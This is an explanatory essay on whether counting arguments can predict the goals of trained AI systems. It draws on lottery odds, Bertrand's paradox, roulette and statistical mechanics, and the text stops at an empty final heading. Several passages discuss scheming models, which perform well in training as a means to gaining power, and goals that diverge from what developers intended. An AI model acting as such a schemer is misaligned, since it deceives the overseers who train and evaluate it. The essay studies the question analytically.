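# When counting arguments can predict the values of trained AI systems

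## What a counting argument claims

A counting argument is an inference that a kind of outcome is likely because most possible outcomes are of that kind. Physicists use such arguments to explain why gases spread out, and creationists have used them against evolution. In AI alignment, which aims to give AI systems the goals their developers intend, people use them to predict what goals a trained system will have.

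The AI version of the argument is roughly that, of all the goals an AI system could have, only a few would turn out well for people if a very capable system pursued them. The conclusion is that unless something singles out those few, training will probably produce a system with one of the others. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith calls this one of the most basic concerns about misalignment: a developer has to hit a narrow class of aligned goals amid a broad class of misaligned ones.

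*Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was…*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), describes a hypothetical AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might come out of training with a preference for smooth arm movements, approving looks from the owner, or bright colours. Any of these preferences would get the barn painted. They would lead to different behaviour only later, when the system is smarter or its surroundings are different. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises a similar worry, that reward shapes what a system does but why the system does it remains largely unknown.

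People disagree about how strong a conclusion the counting argument supports. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares call the preferences of a mature AI "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". In *Counting Arguments and AI*, SE Gyges objects that this claim makes sense only if one imagines drawing a mind at random from an enormous space. Carlsmith gives the argument some weight but doubts that one can conclude that an outcome is likely just because there are more ways for it to happen.

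### A lottery and a pile of car parts

The inference works for a lottery. A Powerball drawing selects five white balls out of 69 and one red ball out of 26, which makes 292,201,338 possible combinations, and one of them wins the jackpot. That count alone is why someone with a single ticket should expect to lose. The North Dakota Lottery gives the odds of the jackpot as 1 in 292,201,338.

But that calculation assumes that every number is equally likely. The Conversation's *Are Powerball drawings and Quick Pick numbers really random* points out that randomness alone doesn't guarantee this. A blind draw from a bag of 10 red and 20 blue marbles is random, but blue is twice as likely as red. Lottery officials take steps to make the assumption true. Under the Florida Administrative Code, staff weigh the ball set after a drawing and send it to the lottery's security division if its weight has changed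 by more than one gram.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, make the same observation about coins and dice, which give equal chances because people build them to. A falling die can take any orientation, but it almost never comes to rest on a corner, as it often would if all orientations were equally likely resting positions.

TribLIVE's *666 an infamous mark of state lottery fix in 1980* recounts how Nick Perry, a broadcaster, and Edward Plevel, a lottery official, rigged a Pennsylvania lottery drawing by injecting paint into every ball except those numbered 4 and 6. Only the lighter, unpainted balls could rise into the machine's tubes. The partners bet heavily on combinations of 4 and 6, and the drawing came up 6-6-6. Every three-digit number was still on the list of possible results, but counting them would not have helped the other players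 predict the drawing, because the list didn't reflect the change to the balls.

Carlsmith illustrates what a naive counting argument neglects with an example he credits to Ben Garfinkel: most arrangements of car parts are not a car, so it will be very difficult to build a car. The premise is true of nearly all arrangements, but nobody builds cars by arranging parts at random, so the number of useless arrangements has almost no bearing on whether the next car will run.

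Gyges finds the same error in the creationist claim that a working protein is as improbable as a tornado assembling a Boeing 747. Natural selection keeps what works in each generation, and working proteins tend to resemble other working proteins. The proteins behind red and green colour vision are about 96% similar, so one could evolve from the other instead of arising from scratch.

AI training may not be like a car factory, because an engineer knows what a finished car is and can test it directly, while a developer mostly tests what an AI does. The barn example concerns goals that such tests fail to distinguish. Seeing where training falls between the lottery machine and the assembly line requires knowing a little about how it works.

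### How training picks a network

Current AI systems run on neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. The weights and a few other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines parameters as the numbers that a model learns from data and that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Their values fix what the network computes for every input, including inputs that nobody has tried.

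Training a network means reducing its loss, a number that measures how badly it does on its training data. For a network that predicts house prices, the loss might be the average squared difference between the predicted price and the real one. Gradient descent reduces the loss by working out which direction to change each parameter, moving all the parameters a small step in those directions, and repeating. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), computes each step from a random batch of the data. Carlsmith reports an informal estimate that training a very large model might take more than a million such steps. In reinforcement learning, where developers reward a system for good outputs, similar small changes make rewarded behaviour more likely.

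The loss usually doesn't determine which network training produces. Modern networks have so many parameters that many different settings often reach exactly the same loss, as Zhao explains in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). Once the training error is zero, the data alone can't distinguish between these settings. Which one training produces then depends on the inductive bias. The standard definition, given by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell in 1980, is "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples (quoted in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, 2025).

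Developers sometimes build the bias in explicitly. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) considers data points that lie on a straight line and a polynomial with many terms, which can produce very wiggly curves. Countless curves pass through all the points. If the loss includes a penalty that grows for the higher terms, the straight line is the best solution because it fits perfectly and has the smallest penalty. The model can still represent the wiggly curves, but their loss is higher.

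More surprisingly, a bias can appear without any penalty. Zhao gives an example small enough to check by hand. The task is to find two non-negative numbers *x* and *y* such that *x* + 2*y* = 1, which has infinitely many solutions. If both numbers start at zero, gradient descent with very small steps arrives at *x* = 0.2, *y* = 0.4, the solution closest to the starting point. If each number is instead written as the square of another number, and gradient descent runs on those other numbers from just above zero, it arrives very near *x* = 0, *y* = 0.5. The equation and the loss at every pair (*x*, *y*) are the same, and only the coordinates in which gradient descent takes its steps have changed. Counting the solutions would not have predicted either result or the change from one to the other.

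### The parts of the argument

Every counting argument has five parts. People who make one often mention only the possibilities and the classes, and omitting the other three parts tends to cause problems.

| Part | Lottery | Car parts | Trained AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space: the possibilities under consideration | 292,201,338 combinations | All arrangements of the parts | Possible goals, or possible parameter settings |
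| Measure: the rule that gives each set of possibilities a size | One unit per combination | One unit per arrangement | In dispute |
| Constraint: what every remaining candidate must satisfy | Five white balls and one red | All the parts are present | Good performance in training |
| Classes: the groups whose sizes one compares | Winning and losing combinations | Cars and non-cars | Intended and unintended goals |
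| Process: what produces the actual outcome | A machine that mixes balls | An assembly line | Gradient descent |

The measure is easy to overlook in a lottery, where it is just counting, but goals can't be measured that way. Carlsmith notes that the space of possible goals isn't well defined and seems to be infinite, so "count" is a loose stand-in for a proper measure, although a real computer can store only finitely many parameter settings. Any measure gives only sizes, and to turn these into probabilities people usually use the principle of indifference, which assigns possibilities equal probability when nothing favours one over another.

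The constraint separates a crude form of the AI argument from a more careful one. The crude form is to count all possible goals and conclude that a friendly one is improbable. This is the car-parts mistake, since it leaves out everything that training does. The careful form, which Carlsmith sets out, is to grant that training will narrow the field to systems that perform well, and to count only those. The barn example also takes this form, since every candidate on its list paints the barn. How gradient descent selects among the candidates that perform well remains open.

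### The odds formula

A short formula shows exactly where the process enters. Take two classes of outcomes, A and B. Give each outcome a selection weight, meaning how readily the process produces it relative to its size under the measure. (These have nothing to do with the weights inside a network.) Then:

> odds of A over B = (measure of A ÷ measure of B) × (average selection weight in A ÷ average selection weight in B)

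The probability of a class is its size times the average selection weight of its members, divided by the same quantity for the whole space. That divisor is the same for A and B, so it cancels when we take the odds. The resulting formula for the odds holds for any process, as long as the measure doesn't assign zero size to things the process produces. Any disagreement can therefore only be about the numbers that go into it.

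We can call the two factors the measure ratio and the selection ratio. The Pennsylvania drawing had 1,000 possible results, of which eight contain only 4s and 6s. The measure ratio for those eight was therefore 8 to 992, or 1 to 124. With fair balls, the selection ratio is 1, and the partners would lose 124 times out of 125. If a few syringes of latex paint raised their chance of winning to 99%, or odds of 99 to 1, the selection ratio must have been 99 × 124, or about 12,300.

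A plain count assumes that the selection ratio is near 1. Some members of a class can still be far more probable than others, provided that the average probability is about the same in both classes, so the assumption is weaker than requiring every outcome to be equally likely. But it is still an assumption about the process, and counting cannot establish it. Carlsmith's doubt about the strict form of the argument concerns this assumption. He points out that the classes differ in ways that might matter to gradient descent, so treating it as a uniform draw may be a poor approximation.

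Suppose that, among the systems that perform well in training, there are 1,000 unintended solutions for each intended one. If every solution were equally likely, the odds would be 1,000 to 1 against an intended solution. Suppose also that gradient descent is, on average, 5,000 times as likely to select a particular intended solution as a particular unintended one. The odds are then 5,000 ÷ 1,000, or 5 to 1 in favour of an intended solution, a probability of about 83%. If the selection ratio were 500, the odds would be 2 to 1 in favour of an unintended solution. A forecast therefore requires both the count and the selection ratio.

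It often helps to do this calculation in bits, where each bit is a factor of two and multiplication becomes addition. Unintended solutions outnumber intended ones by a factor of 1,000, which is log₂ 1,000, or about 9.97 bits, against the intended outcome. Selection favours the intended outcome by a factor of 5,000, which is log₂ 5,000, or about 12.29 bits. The difference is 2.32 bits in favour of the intended outcome, or a factor of 5, as before.

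Very large ratios look less daunting when expressed in bits. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ goals that would make a model a schemer (one that performs well in training as a means to power) for every goal that would not. That ratio is more than a million trillion trillion to one, but it is only 100 bits. If a single step of gradient descent can halve the number of candidates, then 100 such steps would cancel the imbalance, and a large training run has far more steps than that.

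However, halving the candidates improves the odds of an intended solution only if it eliminates a larger share of the unintended ones. If both kinds perform equally well in training, a lower loss gives no reason to expect this. Carlsmith claims only that the imbalance is surmountable if non-schemers have an advantage worth 100 steps. The length of a training run shows that 100 bits is not an absurd amount of selection, but it doesn't show that the selection favours the intended goal.

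There are arguments on both sides about which goals the selection ratio favours. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that developers first train current systems on a vast amount of human writing, which plausibly gives them human-like concepts early on, including helpfulness and harmlessness. That could push the ratio towards intended goals. But *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that the bias towards simplicity helps a model stay smart outside its training data more than it helps the model stay aligned there. Both claims are plausible, but neither provides a number to put into the formula.

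A count can still support a forecast in two situations. In the first, someone knows the selection ratio well enough, as lottery officials do once they have weighed the balls. In the second, the measure ratio is so lopsided that no selection ratio the process could realistically have would cancel it, so one doesn't need to know the selection ratio. The usefulness of a counting argument about a trained AI system's values depends on whether either situation ever holds for them.

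## Choosing the space and the measure

The principle of indifference treats possibilities as equally probable when nothing favours one over another. In John Maynard Keynes's version, which Shackel quotes in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, they are equally probable relative to what we know.

The philosopher Michael Huemer's *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* gives an argument for the principle and an example of how it can go wrong. Suppose a probability measures how much reason a person has to believe something. Someone with no reason to favour A over B has equal reason to believe each, so the two probabilities must be equal. Now suppose a stranger has a playing card in his pocket. There are 52 cards, so the chance that it's the four of clubs is 1/52. But we could also divide the possibilities into a three, a four or something else, and then divide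 the fours into clubs and non-clubs, which makes the chance 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

Nobody finds the second answer tempting. The principle is in more trouble when several answers are tempting at once.

### Chords, cubes and whole numbers

In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand posed a problem about a chord, a straight line joining two points on a circle. In its usual modern form, the question is how likely a random chord is to be longer than a side of the equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. If the circle has radius 1, each side of the triangle lies 1/2 from the centre, so a chord is longer than a side exactly when it passes within 1/2 of the centre. Here are three ways to find the probability:

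1. Choose the two endpoints at random on the circumference. Turn the triangle so that one corner sits at the first endpoint. The corners cut the circumference into three equal arcs, and the chord is long only if the second endpoint lands on the arc opposite the first. The probability is 1/3.
2. Choose a radius, then a random point along it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The chord is long if the point lies on the inner half of the radius. The probability is 1/2.
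3. Choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. The chord is long if the midpoint falls in the inner disc of radius 1/2, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

Each method treats something evenly, and each can produce any chord, though the third must choose arbitrarily among the diameters when the midpoint is the exact centre. All three methods give the diameters, an infinite family of chords, a total probability of zero. Shackel would reject the third method for this reason, but the same reason would rule out the other two.

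The same problem arises without circles in the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's example of a cube factory. The factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If every length is equally likely, the probability that the next cube has a side of half a foot or less is 1/2. Such a cube has faces of at most 1/4 of a square foot, so if every face area is equally likely, the probability is 1/4. If every volume is equally likely, it's 1/8. All three calculations are about the same cubes, and a person who knows nothing else about the factory is as ignorant of the area as of the length.

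In Shackel's formal statement of the principle of indifference for continuous quantities, the probability of a set is its measure divided by the measure of the whole space. The principle therefore can't be applied without a measure, and it doesn't provide one.

Probability can't be spread evenly over an endless list, such as the whole numbers. Suppose that every whole number has the same probability *p*. The probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to infinity if *p* is greater than zero and to zero if *p* is zero. The statistician Bruno de Finetti avoided this problem by denying that the probabilities of infinitely many separate outcomes have to add up to the probability of the whole, but Shackel considers this a severe restriction on probability theory.

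Counting the even numbers among the first thousand, then the first million, doesn't help either, because the proportion depends on the order of the list. It approaches a half in the usual order, but a third in the order 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, and so on, which takes two odd numbers for each even one and still includes every number. If a goal is anything that a finite sentence can describe, the possible goals also form an infinite list. Any ordinary probability distribution over them has to favour some goals over others, so whoever uses one has to choose which goals it favours.

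### Jaynes and the straws

The physicist Jaynes argued in *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973) that Bertrand's question has one right answer. Bertrand didn't specify which way the observer is facing, how large the circle is or where it lies. So Jaynes reasoned that if the question has a definite answer, that answer can't change when we rotate, resize or move the circle.

These demands turn out to be quite restrictive. Consider the chance that a chord's midpoint lies within a distance *r* of the centre of a circle of radius *R*. Rotation tells us only that direction doesn't matter. Resizing tells us more: if we look only at the midpoints inside a smaller circle with the same centre, their pattern has to be a shrunken copy of the whole pattern. That forces the chance to have the form

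> (*r* ÷ *R*)^*q*

for some positive number *q*. The endpoint method doesn't have this form, so the answer 1/3 is out. The radius method has *q* = 1 and the midpoint method has *q* = 2, so both survive.

To decide between them, Jaynes imagined a long straw lying across two overlapping circles of the same size, making a chord in each. Moving from one circle to the other changes the chord's distance from the centre by an amount that depends only on the chord's direction. For the probabilities to agree in both circles, distances have to be evenly spread, so *q* = 1 and the answer is 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague then tossed broom straws onto a five-inch circle on the floor. The chord lengths from 128 successful tosses closely matched the prediction.

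Symmetry can rule out some bad probability assignments. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope complain that one can give any event a 50% chance by saying that it either happens or doesn't. *What makes a probability question well defined part II* answers this for a die. Nothing we know distinguishes the faces, so if a two has a 50% chance, every other face does too, and the six chances add up to 300%. They must add up to 100%, so each face has a 1/6 chance.

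But symmetry doesn't settle Bertrand's problem. Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, derived all three of Bertrand's answers from the same three symmetries. The meaning of "moving the circle" depends on how one picks the chord. If we throw a straw and take the chord that lies along it, moving the circle a little leaves the chord on the same line but changes its midpoint. If we instead throw a dart and take its landing point as the chord's midpoint, the midpoint stays where it is and the chord changes. Requiring the dart's probabilities to stay the same after the move gives *q* = 2, and the answer is 1/4.

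Drory also got 1/3, and tested it by standing a pointed stick upright on the edge of a circle and letting it fall. It fell across the circle in 363 of 700 attempts, and in 123 of those, or 33.9%, it marked a long chord. If the true probability were 1/2, we'd expect about 181 long chords, give or take 10, so a result of 123 would be very unlikely. Tossing straws and dropping a stick are both reasonable ways to pick a chord at random, but they're different processes with different probabilities, and Jaynes's mathematics describes only the straws.

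Jaynes admitted that his method didn't solve every such problem. In one example, a mixture of wine and water is at least half wine, and we want the probability that it is at least three-quarters wine. If the proportion of wine is evenly spread, the probability is 1/2. If the ratio of water to wine is evenly spread between 0 and 1, the probability is 1/3, because the ratio has to be 1/3 or less. Jaynes suspected that the problem leaves so much unspecified that no answer could stay the same under every change it allows.

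### Huemer's rule

Huemer's solution is to spread probability evenly over the possibilities that explain the others. Suppose someone draws a marble from a bag that contains only red, blue and green ones, then turns a lamp on if the marble is red and off otherwise. Spreading probability evenly over the lamp's two states gives a 1/2 chance that it's on, while spreading it evenly over the three colours gives 1/3. Nearly everyone would say 1/3, and Huemer's rule gives the same answer because the draw explains the state of the lamp, not the other way round.

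Similarly, suppose a newly built artificial brain is in one of four million physical states, 100,000 of which are painful. Dividing the possibilities into pain, pleasure and neither would give pain a probability of 1/3. Huemer says it should be 2.5%, because the brain's physical state determines whether it's in pain.

This also gives an answer to a problem much like the cube factory. Sue takes between one and two hours to drive 100 miles. The probability that she took at most an hour and a half is 1/2 if all durations are equally likely, but 2/3 if all speeds between 50 and 100 miles per hour are. Huemer picks 2/3, because her speed explains how long the trip took.

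This seems like an improvement, but the rule takes more knowledge to apply than it seems to. Sue's speed has causes too, such as the traffic and the pressure of her foot on the pedal, and an even spread over those needn't produce an even spread over speeds. For the cube factory, we'd have to find out whether the machine cuts cubes to length or pours a measured volume of metal into a mould. Huemer concedes that we sometimes don't know the most basic level of explanation, and suggests using the most basic one we know of and revising our probabilities if we discover a deeper one. He also concedes that in some cases neither description is more basic, and the rule gives no answer.

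The choice can greatly change the prediction. Suppose that an unknown process can produce A or B, and it has produced A 98 times in a row. If we start by treating every possible sequence of results as equally likely, the chance of another A is still 1/2, so we have learned nothing from the 98 results. If we start by treating every value of the underlying chance of A as equally likely, the chance of another A is 99/100. Huemer prefers the second starting point because he thinks the underlying chance explains the results. By the same reasoning, a philosopher who thinks that chances merely summarise results would have to choose the first.

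For AI systems, the result of applying Huemer's rule would depend heavily on whether a system's goals explain its behaviour or just summarise it.

### A measure as a judgement

Another option is to treat the choice of measure as a judgement about the world, rather than try to derive it from ignorance. Whoever makes that judgement has to defend it like any other. The mathematician Richard von Mises, whom Jaynes quotes as an opponent, held a similar view of Bertrand's problem. He thought that which assumption to make is a question of fact about how the needles are thrown.

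This avoids the contradictions, since nobody has to hold all three answers at once. The obvious drawback is that two people with different measures can both be consistent, even though they can't both be right about what a given process does. We can apply the odds formula with long chords as one class and short chords as the other. The odds of a long chord are 1 to 1 for straws, 1 to 3 for darts and 1 to 2 for sticks. For each measure, the table gives the selection ratio needed to get those odds.

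| What the measure spreads evenly | Measure ratio, long to short | Selection ratio for straws | Selection ratio for darts | Selection ratio for sticks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points along a radius | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Endpoints | 1/2 | 2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Midpoints | 1/3 | 3 | 1 | 3/2 |

In every column, the measure ratio times the selection ratio gives the same number. Changing the measure only changes how much of the answer we attribute to the count and how much to the process. Someone can use midpoints to predict straws correctly if they account for straws favouring long chords by a factor of three, but will get the wrong answer if they assume that the selection ratio is 1.

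When someone calls a measure natural, we should ask whether the process produces outcomes roughly in proportion to it, which is easier to answer for a roulette wheel than for almost any other process.

### Why a roulette wheel is fair

Henri Poincaré's explanation of why roulette wheels are fair works for almost any smooth spread of initial speeds, not just an even one. His approach is therefore known as the method of arbitrary functions.

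A simplified roulette wheel has 36 equal sectors, alternately red and black, and a fixed pointer at the rim. (Real roulette also has a ball and at least one green zero, which mainly complicate the arithmetic.) A croupier pushes the wheel, and friction gradually stops it.

1. The initial speed determines the result. Suppose that friction takes away 0.05 turns per second every second. A wheel that starts at *v* turns per second then makes *v*² ÷ 0.1 turns before it stops, so a wheel that starts at 2 turns per second makes 40 turns.
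2. A tiny change in speed changes the colour. At around 2 turns per second, an extra 0.0007 turns per second carries the wheel one sector further.
3. If we line up all the possible speeds from slow to fast, the results therefore alternate between red and black in very thin bands. Going from 1.8 to 2.2 turns per second takes the wheel from 32.4 to 48.4 turns, which is 576 sectors.
4. A croupier's pushes vary far more than the width of a band. If their spread is smooth, a red band and the black band beside it have nearly the same probability. That is true of every neighbouring pair, so red and black have nearly the same probability overall.

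If the spread of total turns has a single peak, the chance of red differs from 1/2 by at most the width of a sector times the height of the peak. For a bell curve with a standard deviation of two turns, the peak is about 0.2 per turn, so the difference is at most 0.2 ÷ 36, or about 0.6 percentage points. A stronger croupier would have a different curve, and a tired one might have a lopsided curve, but the chance of red would hardly change.

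Bertrand's difficulty has almost disappeared. Assuming an even spread over speeds from 1.8 to 2.2, or over the corresponding numbers of turns, makes no practical difference, because both spreads are smooth and give red about half the time. We still need some measure on the initial speeds, but we can choose the wrong one and still get the right answer.

None of this depends on the gambler's ignorance. If the red sectors were twice as wide as the black ones, red would come up about two-thirds of the time. And if the croupier could repeat a push to within a thousandth of a turn, the same colour could come up on every spin. A gambler who didn't know about this skill would have no more reason than before to prefer red or black, but would be wrong to expect an even split. Dice work similarly. A die tumbles and bounces so much that small differences in the throw change which face ends up on top.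 The faces are equally likely only if the die is also symmetrical, since a loaded die can tumble just as much and still favour some faces.

Jaynes came close to this explanation. He wrote that having no reason to prefer one event to another "is not enough to make them occur equally often", and that a precise enough machine could toss straws to produce any pattern of chords on a given circle. He trusted his answer in practice because people lack the skill to produce one pattern on one circle and a different pattern on the circle next to it. He hoped that someone would define a space of all possible degrees of skill and show that nearly all of it leads to the symmetrical answer, but he hadn't seen how to do it.

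### Counting the measures

Belrose and Pope argue in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the principle of indifference is invalid in general, and that without it one can't infer that training will probably produce the more numerous kind of network. They note that most philosophers respond to paradoxes like Bertrand's by calling the principle false. They also parody the counting argument, using the same kind of reasoning to "prove" that neural networks can't generalise.

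They are right that ignorance alone doesn't turn a count into a probability, but their title claims more. A roulette player who counts red sectors doesn't need the principle of indifference, because the wheel's mechanism justifies the count. So the principle's failure removes one reason for trusting a count of goals, but something about training might still provide a better one. The failure also gives no reason to think the intended goals are likely.

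In the discussion below their essay, one commenter defended the counting argument by saying AI systems end up with goals unlike human values under every measure that seems reasonable. Another objected that if we weight goals by their probability, it's unclear what the counting adds. A good estimate can be likely even when wrong values far outnumber good ones. If we flip a biased coin 1,000 times and get 600 heads, we can be confident that the coin's true bias is close to 0.6. The usual margin of error runs from about 0.57 to 0.63, which is only 6% of the range from 0 to 1.

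A similar dispute broke out on an AI safety forum in May 2026, after a post compared counting goals to drawing a map. A trained mind is immensely complicated, and when we describe it by its goals, we project it onto a much simpler space. Projections can distort sizes. Greenland looks about as large as Africa on a Mercator map, though Africa has about 14 times its area. Friendly goals might also look rare or common depending on the projection, so the post's author thought we should study how training selects minds before we trust any estimate of the proportion of goals that are friendly.

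A commenter replied that this only moves the problem up a level, because almost none of the many ways to spread our uncertainty over minds give a large share to minds that value human happiness. The author answered that this reply was a counting argument about counting arguments and had the same weakness.

I think the author's answer is correct but limited, and philosophers had already considered the same approach for chords. If we don't know which method someone used to pick a chord, we might weight the methods equally. Averaging their probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 gives 13/36, but a fourth method could change the average, and there are infinitely many methods. Shackel argues that being indifferent over all possible measures requires a measure on those measures, that there is no natural one, and that going up another level repeats the problem.

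Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi (2014), in *Solving the hard problem of Bertrand's paradox*, tried to do it anyway by averaging over every way of tossing the stick or pebble. Sassoli de Bianchi replied to Shackel's criticisms in October 2026 with *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox*, which represents each way of tossing a stick as a spread of probability along a line from 0 to 2. Suppose we can cut this line into pieces of equal length and shuffle them without changing how we weight the different spreads. He proves that pieces of equal length then have the same average probability, so the average is even. Infinitely many weightings meet this condition, and they all give 1/2 as the answer for the stick.

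That is a real reply to Shackel, but it depends on knowing which pieces have equal length. Sassoli de Bianchi also proved that averaging can't tell us this, because no spread of probability stays the same under both shuffling and stretching. Only an even spread stays the same under shuffling, and on a line from 0 to 2 it puts half the probability between 0 and 1. If we squeeze that half of the line into the part from 0 to 1/2 and expand the other half to fill the rest, half the probability lies in a quarter of the line, so the spread is no longer even.

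If we average over measures on goals in this even-handed way, the share of friendly goals is exactly their share under the notion of size we started with. The averaging therefore adds no evidence for the commenter's argument. For a stick, physics can provide the notion of size, because there's essentially one way to measure sets of straight lines that doesn't change when we move or rotate the plane. Nobody has found a comparable symmetry for goals.

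The author was tempted to conclude that we shouldn't assign a probability here, a position known as Knightian uncertainty. The commenter replied with a bet in which a person wins a billion dollars if superintelligent AI doesn't kill everyone and loses one cent if it does, assuming both sides can collect. Refusing would be absurd, but accepting reveals only that the person thinks the chance of survival is above about one in 100 billion. They could still have no idea whether it is 5% or 95%. Lohn (2026) likewise argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that policymakers don't have to ask experts for a single probability.

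A better version of the commenter's argument wouldn't count measures. Poincaré described a class of spreads of speed and showed that red and black are equally likely under all of them, so he didn't need to know which spreads are more common. Someone could try the same with goals by listing the measures that there's some reason to take seriously and showing that friendly goals have a small share under each. If that worked, the choice between those measures wouldn't matter much. But the commenter asserted this for "almost any" measure without saying which measures qualify, and we should surely take seriously a measure that reflects training on human writing.

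The commenter's partial answer was that a distribution needs a lot of specific information to make friendly goals likely. That's true if friendly goals have a tiny share to begin with, but training puts in a lot of specific information. The author compared training to evolution. Perhaps only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs. But evolution produces legs quite readily, so we'd be badly wrong to infer from that fraction that intelligent animals rarely have legs. We know this because we can look at animals. The author admitted that we don't know how hard it is to set up a training process that produces friendliness as readily.

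By the end, the two were closer than they first seemed. The author agreed that counts provide some evidence, though less of it the further the count is from how training works. The commenter offered illustrative numbers in which the chance that a superintelligent network is friendly depends almost entirely on training: essentially zero for a random network, about 20% for one built on a network trained on existing data, and perhaps 50% after further training.

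## Why counting works in statistical mechanics

Counting arguments have worked best in statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that explains the bulk behavior of matter from the motion of its particles. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without knowing where any of its molecules are. They can also explain why the air in a room never rushes into one half, although no law of motion forbids it. Both results come from counting the possible arrangements of molecules, and this counting is reliable because of particular facts about how molecules move.

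### Microstates and macrostates

A microstate of a gas specifies the position and velocity of every particle. For *N* particles that takes 6*N* numbers, so physicists treat a microstate as a point in a 6*N*-dimensional space called phase space. A macrostate is a coarser description, such as the density and temperature in each part of the container. A huge number of microstates usually fit the same macrostate.

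Suppose a box holds four particles and we record only how many are in the left half. There are 16 ways to assign the particles to the two halves. Six of them put two particles on each side, and only one puts all four on the left. If the 16 ways are equally likely, an even split is six times as likely as having all four on the left.

The microcanonical ensemble consists of all the microstates with a given energy, volume and number of particles. Positions and velocities vary continuously, so physicists measure volumes in phase space instead of counting points, and they give equal volumes equal probability. If *W* is the number (or volume) of microstates in a macrostate, the macrostate's entropy is

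> *S* = *k* ln *W*

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The formula is on Ludwig Boltzmann's tombstone in Vienna, although he never wrote it in quite that form, according to Baldovin, Gradenigo and colleagues (2024), in *On the foundations of statistical mechanics*. Because of the logarithm, doubling the number of microstates always adds the same amount of entropy.

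### A gas in a box

Suppose someone removes a wall that confines *N* particles to the left half of a box. Each particle now has twice as much room, so the volume of possible microstates grows by a factor of 2^*N*. If all the microstates are equally likely and the particles don't affect one another's positions, the chance of finding every particle back in the left half is 1 in 2^*N*.

With ten particles, the chance that all of them are on the left is 1 in 1,024. If a new arrangement comes up every thousandth of a second, this happens about once a second. With 100 particles, it happens about once every 4 × 10¹⁹ years, which is roughly three billion times the age of the universe.

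Small departures from an even split are common, but they become smaller relative to the number of particles as the gas gets larger. The average number of particles on the left is *N* ÷ 2 and the standard deviation is √*N* ÷ 2, so a typical departure is 1/√*N* of the average. *Necessity of entanglement for the typicality argument in statistical mechanics* (2025) notes that this rule assumes the parts of the system are statistically independent.

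The table compares 100 particles with 10²³, which is about the number of molecules in four litres of air.

| | *N* = 100 | *N* = 10²³ |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all the particles are on the left | 1 in 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1 in 10^(3 × 10²²) |
| Typical departure from an even split | 10% | 0.0000000003% |
| Chance that more than 51% are on the left | 38% | 1 in 10^(9 × 10¹⁸) |
| Entropy gained when the wall goes (joules per kelvin) | 10⁻²¹ | 0.96 |

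Counting can rule out only extreme arrangements of 100 particles, but with 10²³ particles it can rule out any departure from the typical arrangement that an ordinary instrument could detect.

Boltzmann used the same reasoning for velocities. He divided the possible positions and velocities of one particle into cells, then calculated how much phase-space volume corresponds to each way of distributing the particles among the cells. For a given total energy, nearly all the volume corresponds to one pattern, the Maxwell distribution, in which the velocities along any direction form a bell curve. Baldovin and colleagues point out that the fraction of the volume that doesn't fit this pattern shrinks exponentially as the number of particles grows.

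### Five conditions

Five conditions make this count a good guide to what a gas will do:

1. The motion preserves the measure.
2. The count includes every constraint that matters.
3. The predictions are about averages over many particles.
4. The imbalance is so large that no moderate reweighting of the microstates would change the result.
5. The motion doesn't stay trapped in a small region.

The gas's dynamics preserve the measure because of Liouville's theorem. A small blob of neighbouring points in phase space, each a possible microstate of the gas, may stretch into long, tangled threads over time, but its volume never changes. With friction, the volume can shrink. If we describe a pendulum only by its angle and speed, friction brings every swing to rest, so a large region of starting states shrinks to a point. The size of a starting region is then a poor guide to where the pendulum ends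 up.

Liouville's theorem also helps with the cube factory problem, where there was no reason to prefer an even spread over lengths to one over volumes. Baldovin and colleagues ask the same question about gases: "uniform with respect to which variables?" The theorem gives a reason to choose positions and momenta (mass times velocity), because an even spread over them stays even as the particles move. An even spread over each particle's kinetic energy generally wouldn't survive the collisions. Lebowitz, in *Microscopic Reversibility and Macroscopic Behavior*, writes that without this invariance the link between volume and probability would be impossible or at least very problematic. However, the theorem doesn't prove that the probabilities were even to begin with.

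The count has to include the right constraints. If nobody removes the wall, the gas stays in its half of the box, but counting arrangements over the whole box would give odds of about 2^*N* to 1 against that. Conserved quantities such as energy act like walls in phase space, since the motion can't cross from one value to another. If we leave one out, we count microstates that the gas can never reach.

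The predictions also have to be about suitable quantities, such as density and pressure, which add up or average the contributions of a vast number of molecules. Counting can't predict whether one particular molecule is on the left, because the chance is 1/2 however large the gas is. The mathematician Aleksandr Khinchin proved that for suitable quantities, averages over time agree with averages over the ensemble for most starting states, though his proof doesn't cover realistic forces between particles.

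Even then, we have to allow some tolerance. An exactly even split is the most likely single result, but its probability is only about 8% for 100 particles and about 2.5 in a trillion for 10²³. The physicist David Lavis has used toy models to make the related point that the largest macrostate needn't fill most of phase space. Here, the splits that are even to within a tiny margin together fill nearly all of it.

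### How much reweighting the count can survive

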